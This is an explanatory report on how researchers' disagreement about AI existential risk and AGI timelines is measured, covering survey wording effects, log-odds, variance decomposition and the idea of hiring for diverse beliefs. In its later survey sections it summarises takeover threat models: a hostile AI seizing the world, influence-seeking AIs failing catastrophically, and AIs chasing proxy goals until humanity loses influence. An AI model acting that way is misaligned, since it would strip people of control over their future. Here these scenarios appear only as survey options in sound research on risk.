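# Measuring how far researchers disagree about AI risk, and whether to hire by it

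## What is measured when beliefs about AI risk are compared

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it may become. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the two ends of the range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, a prominent machine learning researcher, believes the chance is effectively zero. Experts' forecasts of when AI will be able to match people at most work also differ by decades.

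Researchers have tried several ways of measuring these differences. Some send one questionnaire to thousands of people. Others run forecasting tournaments, survey the same panel every month, or ask opponents to work out together what would change their minds. Others map the arguments so that each person can mark the step where they stop agreeing. The results matter for deciding how seriously to take the risk, and possibly for hiring. An organisation that works on AI safety (preventing serious harm from advanced AI) may not want all its staff to start from the same assumptions, and measuring beliefs might help it find people with different ones.

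### Credences, priors and cruxes

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim at a given time. A *prior* is the credence the person held before taking in some body of evidence. Surveys record current credences, not priors, though people in this field often use "priors" to mean current beliefs.

Suppose Ana starts with a 1% credence that AI will cause a catastrophe and Ben starts with 20%. Both then see the same evidence and judge it four times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells each of them to multiply their odds by four. Ana goes from 1:99 to 4:99, which is just under 4%. Ben goes from 1:4 to 4:4, which is 50%. A survey at that point would record 4% and 50%, but wouldn't show that the two had read the evidence identically.

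*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents cannot disagree if they begin with identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final credences. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. So when two experts disagree about AI, they may have started with different priors, seen different evidence, or reasoned badly, and their credences alone don't show which. Colleagues can remove a difference in evidence by sharing what they know, but a difference in priors may remain however much they share.

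A *crux* is a claim or future event whose truth would substantially change a person's view on the main question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives an example. A skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, and the chance of some nearer event at 20%. The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 1%. It must match the skeptic's current estimate, because someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. A good crux is therefore one where the two resulting estimates are far apart and neither outcome is nearly certain.

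### One label, several events

*P(doom)* is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization among the outcomes people include, and says there is no standard way to calculate the probability.

The figures in circulation for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, show how much depends on the choice of outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts him at about 50%. Futurism's *AI Caramba* quotes him at 10–20%. The smaller figure was for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. In 2023 Christiano wrote out his guesses separately:

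- 22% for an AI takeover, with or without mass death;
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete;
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that same ten-year window, by takeover, mass death or some other route such as a permanent dystopia.

Only the 46% is close to the "about 50%" that appears beside his name. Two of his deadlines are also counted from an invention rather than a calendar date, so comparing them with a forecast for 2100 requires knowing when he expects the invention.

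Researchers who run formal studies write down their definitions, but the definitions differ. The table compares a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), with two that the Forecasting Research Institute put to a "concerned" group and a "skeptical" group. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

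| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None in the question | 5% |
| Concerned / skeptical groups | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 25% / 0.10% |
| Concerned / skeptical groups | Extinction, loss of half the population, or very low well-being, because of AI | Next 1,000 years | 40% / 30% |

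"Unrecoverable collapse" meant that, for at least a million years, either world output would stay below $1 trillion a year or the population would stay below one million. Someone who was sure that AI systems would permanently take all power but leave eight billion people alive and comfortable could reasonably answer close to 100% to the 2023 question, which counts disempowerment, and close to zero to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about 2100. One reader of the institute's summary made a similar complaint, estimating that extinction accounts for perhaps a fifth of the total probability of extremely bad outcomes.

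The gap between the two groups nearly closes in the last row of the table, which has both a longer deadline and a wider list of disasters. The medians alone can't show how much of the convergence comes from each change. The institute did find a difference in timing, with the skeptics spreading their probability over the whole thousand years and the concerned group concentrating theirs before 2100.

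Philosophers have the same trouble defining existential catastrophe. Greaves discusses four broad approaches in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The simplest is to define it as extinction, which she considers useful, but this leaves out outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone. Another is to define it as a loss of value, which requires specifying whether that means the value the future turns out to have or the value one could have expected of it. Less formally, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options included AI keeping a thousand people alive in a space station forever, and AI freezing humanity and thawing it out once the Earth is habitable again.

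The differences between these disasters matter because, as *Taboo P(doom)* argues, they plausibly call for different responses. Two people can give the same probability of doom when one expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. The essay also notes that some listeners take "the probability that we're doomed" to mean the probability that disaster is already inevitable, rather than the probability that it will happen.

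The same care is needed with a *timeline*, which is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

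The even chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century at all, so "AGI by 2050" would overstate the result. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. AGI then becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065. A looser definition of AGI would presumably make all of these dates earlier. Field reports that participants in earlier surveys gave different answers under different definitions.

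### How far apart two numbers are

Once the event and the date are fixed, a study must still choose how to summarize the answers. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question in the table, and their median was 5% while their mean was 16.2%. Most studies report the median because a minority with very high answers raises the mean without changing the median. The *interquartile range* covers the middle half of the sorted answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them said less than 10% and a quarter said more than 50%, so the interquartile range was over 40 percentage points wide.

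Percentage points are not always a good ruler. The two groups' medians of 0.1% and 25% are about 25 points apart. So are 40% and 65%. Yet the person at 0.1% regards catastrophe as a one-in-a-thousand freak and the person at 25% regards it as a live possibility, while the people at 40% and 65% both think it could easily go either way. The *log-odds* scale separates these cases. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is

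$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which comes to −6.9 for 0.1%, −1.1 for 25%, −0.4 for 40% and 0.6 for 65%. The first pair is 5.8 apart and the second pair 1.0.

Distance on the log-odds scale corresponds to strength of evidence, because under Bayes's rule evidence multiplies the odds and so adds to the log-odds. Moving someone from 0.1% to 25% takes evidence about 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while moving them from 40% to 65% takes evidence not quite three times as likely. Ana and Ben were 19 percentage points apart before they saw their evidence and 46 points apart afterwards, although they agreed entirely about what the evidence meant. In log-odds, the gap was 3.2 both times.

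Log-odds also distort comparisons at the bottom of the scale. The distance from 0.0001% to 0.01% is the same as the distance from 1% to 50%, about 4.6 in log-odds, but the first gap probably reflects less real difference of opinion, since few people have an intuitive sense of a one-in-a-million chance. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. An answer of exactly zero has no log-odds, so an analyst has to drop it or replace it with an arbitrary small number.

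Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how much evidence it would take to bring two people to agree. Percentage points are often better for decisions, because the expected harm from a catastrophe rises in proportion to its probability. But they can still mislead, since one of the institute's skeptics held that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

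### Disagreement and doubt

Forecasts can be widely spread because people hold different central estimates, which is *between-person disagreement*, or because each person is unsure, which is *within-person uncertainty*. If every expert in a group says "2045, give or take twenty years", the group has a lot of within-person uncertainty but no between-person disagreement.

Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If one picks a forecaster at random and then draws a date from that forecaster's distribution, then

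total variance = average of the within-person variances + variance of the people's means.

Three researchers might expect human-level AI in 2035, 2045 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each forecast has a variance of 5² = 25, so the average within-person variance is also 25. The researchers' means lie 10, 0 and 10 years from the group mean of 2045, so the variance between them is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 ≈ 66.7. The total variance is 25 + 66.7 = 91.7, and disagreement accounts for about 73% of it.

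If the same three researchers become less certain, with standard deviations of ten years and the same central dates, the within-person part of the variance rises to 100 and the total to 166.7. The share due to disagreement falls to 40%, even though their central dates are as far apart as before. The share therefore measures how large people's differences are relative to their doubts, but does not by itself show how large either is. Murphy and colleagues report that 51% of the variation on the real panel was between forecasters.

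*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and attributes most of the experts' differences to the latter.

The method suits quantities such as dates and percentages better than yes-or-no events. For a yes-or-no event, a person with credence $p$ has a within-person variance of $p(1-p)$, which is large unless $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If one forecaster gives 0.1% and another gives 25%, a 250-fold difference, disagreement accounts for only about 14% of the total variance. Quoting that figure alone would make a very large dispute sound minor.

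Estimates can also be noisy. Christiano has said that he might give 50% one day and 33% another without having learned anything. If researchers ask each person only once, this noise is included in the between-person variation, and people seem to disagree more than they do. The obvious remedy is to ask again later, though by then some people will have changed their minds for good reasons.

### From measurement to hiring

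An employer who wants a team whose members think differently about AI can ask people about their beliefs directly, or can hire people of different demographic backgrounds or professions and assume that their beliefs will differ too. Profession, at least, is an inconsistent guide to beliefs. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but the safety researchers in Field's sample, only about ten people, held clearly different views from the academics and engineers. Differences of background may be worth having for other reasons, which measuring beliefs about AI wouldn't capture.

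Whether direct measurement is a good idea depends on three separate questions:

1. Can anyone measure divergence in beliefs well enough that the result reflects lasting differences between people, and not the wording of a question or the mood of the day?
2. Would a team chosen for divergence do better work than a team chosen in some other way?
3. Would the selection survive contact with candidates, who may learn which answers get them hired, and with colleagues, whose views a newcomer may come to share?

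Answering yes to any one of these questions leaves the other two open. A psychologist could measure a belief precisely and find that it makes no difference to anyone's work, and a team with mixed beliefs could do better work for a year and then come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute reports suggestive evidence about how such agreement might arise. For both concerned and skeptical participants, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks people would more likely treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than simply follow their peers, but it could not separate the two explanations.

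## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Four times since 2016, it has asked researchers who published at leading AI venues when they expect machines to outperform people and how good or bad the result might be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its newest results, from answers given in December 2024.

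The respondents' forecasts, averaged together, give a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) by 2042. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial-press account of the results, also reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

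The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but researchers became only somewhat more worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is 5% when slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, and 10% when slightly more than half do. Counting all three versions of the question together, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

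Their estimates also remained far apart. About half gave less than 10%, a quarter gave between 10% and 25%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% no change.

These answers were about 21 months old when they were published. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a newer poll by Cybernews, in which more than 40% of 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Opinion may have moved toward caution since 2024, but this poll is weak evidence of that because it was small and asked a different question.

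### From individual answers to a date

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published the year before at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 it invited a similar number, and 15% took part and were paid $50 each. The 2016 and 2022 waves covered only NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably explains little of the change between 2022 and 2023.

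Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes. AI Impacts also uses random assignment to test the wording of its questions. It gives two randomly chosen groups differently worded versions of a question, and if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must have caused the difference.

Everyone who forecasts a date gives three points on a curve. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and say how likely HLMI is by each. To each person's three points AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible type of probability curve that starts at zero today and can have a long tail into the future. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$'s curve gives to HLMI within $t$ years, the group's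 forecast is the plain average over all $n$ people:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may be one that no respondent would name. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive between 2030 and 2035, and another is certain that it won't arrive before 2100. Their average stays at 50% from 2035 to 2100, although neither has any doubt about those years. A group of people who were all equally unsure could produce much the same curve, so we can't tell from the averaged curve alone whether researchers disagree with each other or are each unsure.

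The confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around the curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They explain that this is because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average. It doesn't mean that researchers' views had moved closer together.

The estimate also depends on how the answers are summarized. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, reports that the median respondent expected an even chance of machines taking over all human labor within 100 years, by 2116. The averaged curve for the same wave reaches 50% in 2136, probably in part because it also includes the respondents who were asked about fixed dates.

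### The 2023 wave

The 2023 wave, with 2,778 respondents, is still the largest of the four and has the fullest published analysis. Its average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run if someone builds it. They divided 100% of the probability among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

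Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Sorting these researchers into optimists and pessimists would therefore discard most of what they reported.

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One of the three is the question in the table in section 1.

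| What the respondent estimated | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this, with no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median in the second row is twice the median for AI catastrophe by any route, even though losing control of AI is only one of those routes and can't be more likely than all of them together. The doubling is again mostly an effect of round numbers, since the shares giving at least 10% differ by only four points. With groups of this size, random assignment alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If the gap is real, it looks like a mistake in reasoning, perhaps because naming a specific mechanism makes the disaster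 easier to imagine.

The six-point drop for the hundred-year version is harder to attribute to chance, and it may be reasonable. One commenter in the online discussion *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk lies more than a century away. It is less far-fetched for someone who expects it to take about a century for machines to take over every occupation, as the same survey's respondents did on average when AI Impacts asked them about occupations.

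### How much comes from the wording

That forecast about occupations is the survey's best-known oddity. Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks some respondents about the *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the average forecast for each reaches a 50% probability.

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation (all occupations) | Gap |
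|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could remain unautomated for another half century. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before people answer the occupation question, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead them to give a later date for all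 occupations.

Whether the question fixes dates or probabilities also has a large effect. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed dates put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves, though the shift drew far more attention. The shift was still real, since even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that both groups combined gave in 2022.

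So a survey that says "2047" and another that says "2116" may have found no disagreement between people at all.

By contrast, answers about catastrophe barely depend on which of the three direct versions a respondent got. Across all three, about 46.5% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, so the total variance in whether a person did so is 0.465 × 0.535, or about 0.249. Splitting that variance as in Section 1, the part between versions is about 0.0013, or about half of one percent of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between people, including any random variation in their answers.

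This holds only for three very similar questions. The difference is larger between the five-outcome question, where the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and the direct question with no deadline, where the mean was 16.2%. Respondents to the five-outcome question were told to assume that HLMI exists, which should have raised their answers, if anything. Their answers may be lower because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and some may have counted permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

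Karger and colleagues (2023) produced a far larger effect by changing the format. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, disputes that this undermines the 5% median. It argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. And people who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't, whereas one would expect reflection to lower the numbers if they were only a product of the format. These points are reasonable,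 but an experiment that gave the "1 in X" format to a random part of the next sample would settle the matter much better.

### Dietterich's objection and the people who stay away

In early 2024, after headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, Scientific American published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article included a complaint from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that many of the survey's questions assume the perspective of people who already expect doom.

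One worry is that the questions themselves lead people to think of catastrophe. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents read about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. The five-outcome question is also about as balanced as a question on this subject can be, since it offers an extremely good future as well as an extremely bad one, and the median for the extremely bad one was still 5%. But the mean was much lower there than in the direct question, 9% compared with 16.2%, so Dietterich has a point about the larger figures. Journalists who quote the 16.2% should also mention the 9%.

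The other worry is that people with little patience for such questions don't take part, leaving a sample of the concerned. AI Impacts has several pieces of evidence against this:

- The 2023 invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. Even if everyone who left or skipped had been among the least concerned, the median would still be 5%.
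- In 2022 it sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of the University of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates didn't differ in any systematic way, though AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.
- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

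The last of these is the most persuasive, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey out of passion for it. It rules out an excess of enthusiasts, but skeptics could still be underrepresented.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but only 15% of those contacted responded. For the median of everyone contacted to be 5% or more, roughly 49% of non-respondents would have to hold the same view. The median would therefore fall below 5% if the share holding that view were more than about nine percentage points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, which is not a very large bias. AI Impacts estimates from a tiny informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If all of those would have answered below 5% and the others resembled the respondents, about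 52% of non-respondents would still be at 5% or more, and the overall median would narrowly stay at that level.

Where AI Impacts could compare groups directly, the biases were small or made the results less alarming. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less than average. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a fuller sample of them would make the results more alarming.

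Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' surveys, since those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early.

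Some people object to giving any number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control over the future before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, others considered it low, and a third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. In a survey that accepts only probabilities, people in the third group would have to invent a number or drop out.

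### Asking about concerns instead

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes rather than their forecasts. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

That 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' medians, because a researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still be more concerned about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts found the same ordering when it asked about concern rather than probability. In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said the same of scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe.

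The wording of attitude questions can also hide how much people differ. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. One person might call a 2% chance plausible while another reserves the word for 30%, so two people with the same estimate could give opposite answers. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem but requires a precision that many respondents don't have.

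AI Impacts says that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite, excluded about 20% of completed surveys and reported no effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts has an interest in criticizing a rival survey, but the response rate alone is a good reason to be careful with the 3%. Neither survey can replace the other. The question about concerns may be more useful to an employer who wants to know what researchers would choose to work on.

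### Reasons, changes of mind and accuracy

A respondent's probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it, but AI Impacts also asks about a few steps in the arguments. One is the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress, including progress in AI, more than ten times faster within about five years. Opinion in 2016 was spread fairly evenly, with 12% of respondents thinking the argument quite likely to be right, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

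Another step is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, so people can evidently accept an argument for danger without concluding that they should act differently.

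These answers show that researchers disagree about the steps, but not which steps explain their disagreement about the outcome. Finding that out would require comparing each person's view of the steps with the same person's estimate of catastrophe. Random assignment makes this harder because relatively few people answered any particular pair of questions. Field's much smaller 2025 survey examined in more detail which arguments experts know.

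It is also hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds, because AI Impacts draws a new sample each time and only a minority can have taken part before. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner and to fear it less, or perhaps different people answered. Some differences between groups do persist. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. A difference that recurs in three samples is unlikely to be temporary, but it wouldn't let anyone predict a particular job candidate's views.

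AI Impacts itself observes that the forecasts differ so widely that most of them must be far wrong. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. The HLMI forecasts also can't be checked soon. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be almost no evidence against a forecast that gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then.

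The shorter-range questions offer a better test. In 2023 each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, which included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without human help. The average forecast was at least a 50% chance that each of these two would be feasible by 2028. About 250 people forecast each task, so one could check whether researchers who expected fast progress predicted it more accurately than those who expected slow progress. Even a clear result would only show who is good at predicting what machines can do, and those people could still be poor judges of whether AI will kill people.

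## Surveys of AI safety researchers and of the arguments experts know

An employer who wants a wider range of beliefs on a safety team also needs to know what people in AI safety already believe. Several surveys cover this group, all smaller than AI Impacts'. On average, people in AI safety rate the risk higher and expect powerful AI sooner than machine-learning researchers do, but they disagree a good deal among themselves.

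### The field in 2026

The newest of these surveys dates from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The middle half spans 1.8 in log-odds, so evidence that multiplied someone's odds by about six would move them from the bottom of that range to the top.

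Some of this spread comes from respondents interpreting "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures that preserve few or none of humanity's values.

The respondents disagreed less about timelines. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. In a sample of 59, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong slightly more than one time in twenty.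 An employer couldn't infer much about a candidate's P(doom) from their timeline.

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, had given them memos by central members of that cluster to read, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any. Another commenter proposed judging intellectual diversity by whether the organisers had invited the harshest critics of the consensus from each school of thought, rather than by head counts. The same test would be reasonable for a hiring round.

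### Similar totals, different disasters

Earlier surveys also found wide disagreement. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021, and 44 answered. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity does too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The medians were 20% and 30%, and the answers Bensinger quotes range from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger did not mention extinction in either question, and one respondent pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible.

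Two of the quoted respondents answered 20% to the question about research. On the question about AI systems, one again answered 20% and the other answered 90%, explaining that enough technical research would be necessary but far from sufficient. A survey with only the question about research would have recorded these two people as agreeing.

Answers also differed by employer. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, gave much higher estimates than everyone else, as a reader had predicted in a forum discussion of the *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Four people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave about 10% for both questions. These comparisons rest on very few people, because only 27 respondents named an employer and only five of those named MIRI.

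The same reader was surprised that the survey's averages were higher than most of about fifteen earlier estimates, which came largely from people at the same organisations. Perhaps worried people were keener to answer Bensinger. People may also tone down the numbers they give in public. Another commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving early when talking to people whom high numbers might put off. They had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities even in a survey of researchers.

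Clarke, Carlier and Schuett studied the routes to disaster directly. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

- a single AI with hostile goals that quickly becomes capable of taking over the world;
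- many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence, and that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about, so that humanity slowly loses influence;
- a war that AI makes worse;
- deliberate misuse;
- something else.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "something else". Although these medians are similar, individual respondents differed widely. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

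Suppose two researchers both have a P(doom) of 20%, but one thinks a single hostile AI would be the cause in 70% of cases and the other thinks 5%. Their overall probabilities for that scenario are then 14% and 1%. They would disagree about what to work on even though they agree about how much the world should worry. The survey doesn't show how common such pairs are, because its question assumed a catastrophe, but a quarter of respondents gave the single hostile AI a probability of 5% or less.

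Respondents' median confidence in these numbers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI, though some may have come to think that another disaster would happen first.

### Which work helps, and what colleagues think

Safety researchers also disagree about what to do. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power, for example by building a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly toward fewer resources for preventing the more familiar danger of AI systems taking over in pursuit of their own goals. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields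 that most needed significantly more resources, and it came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. The summit's reading list is more likely to have influenced the result on human takeovers than any other, since some of the most popular memos argued for more resources there.

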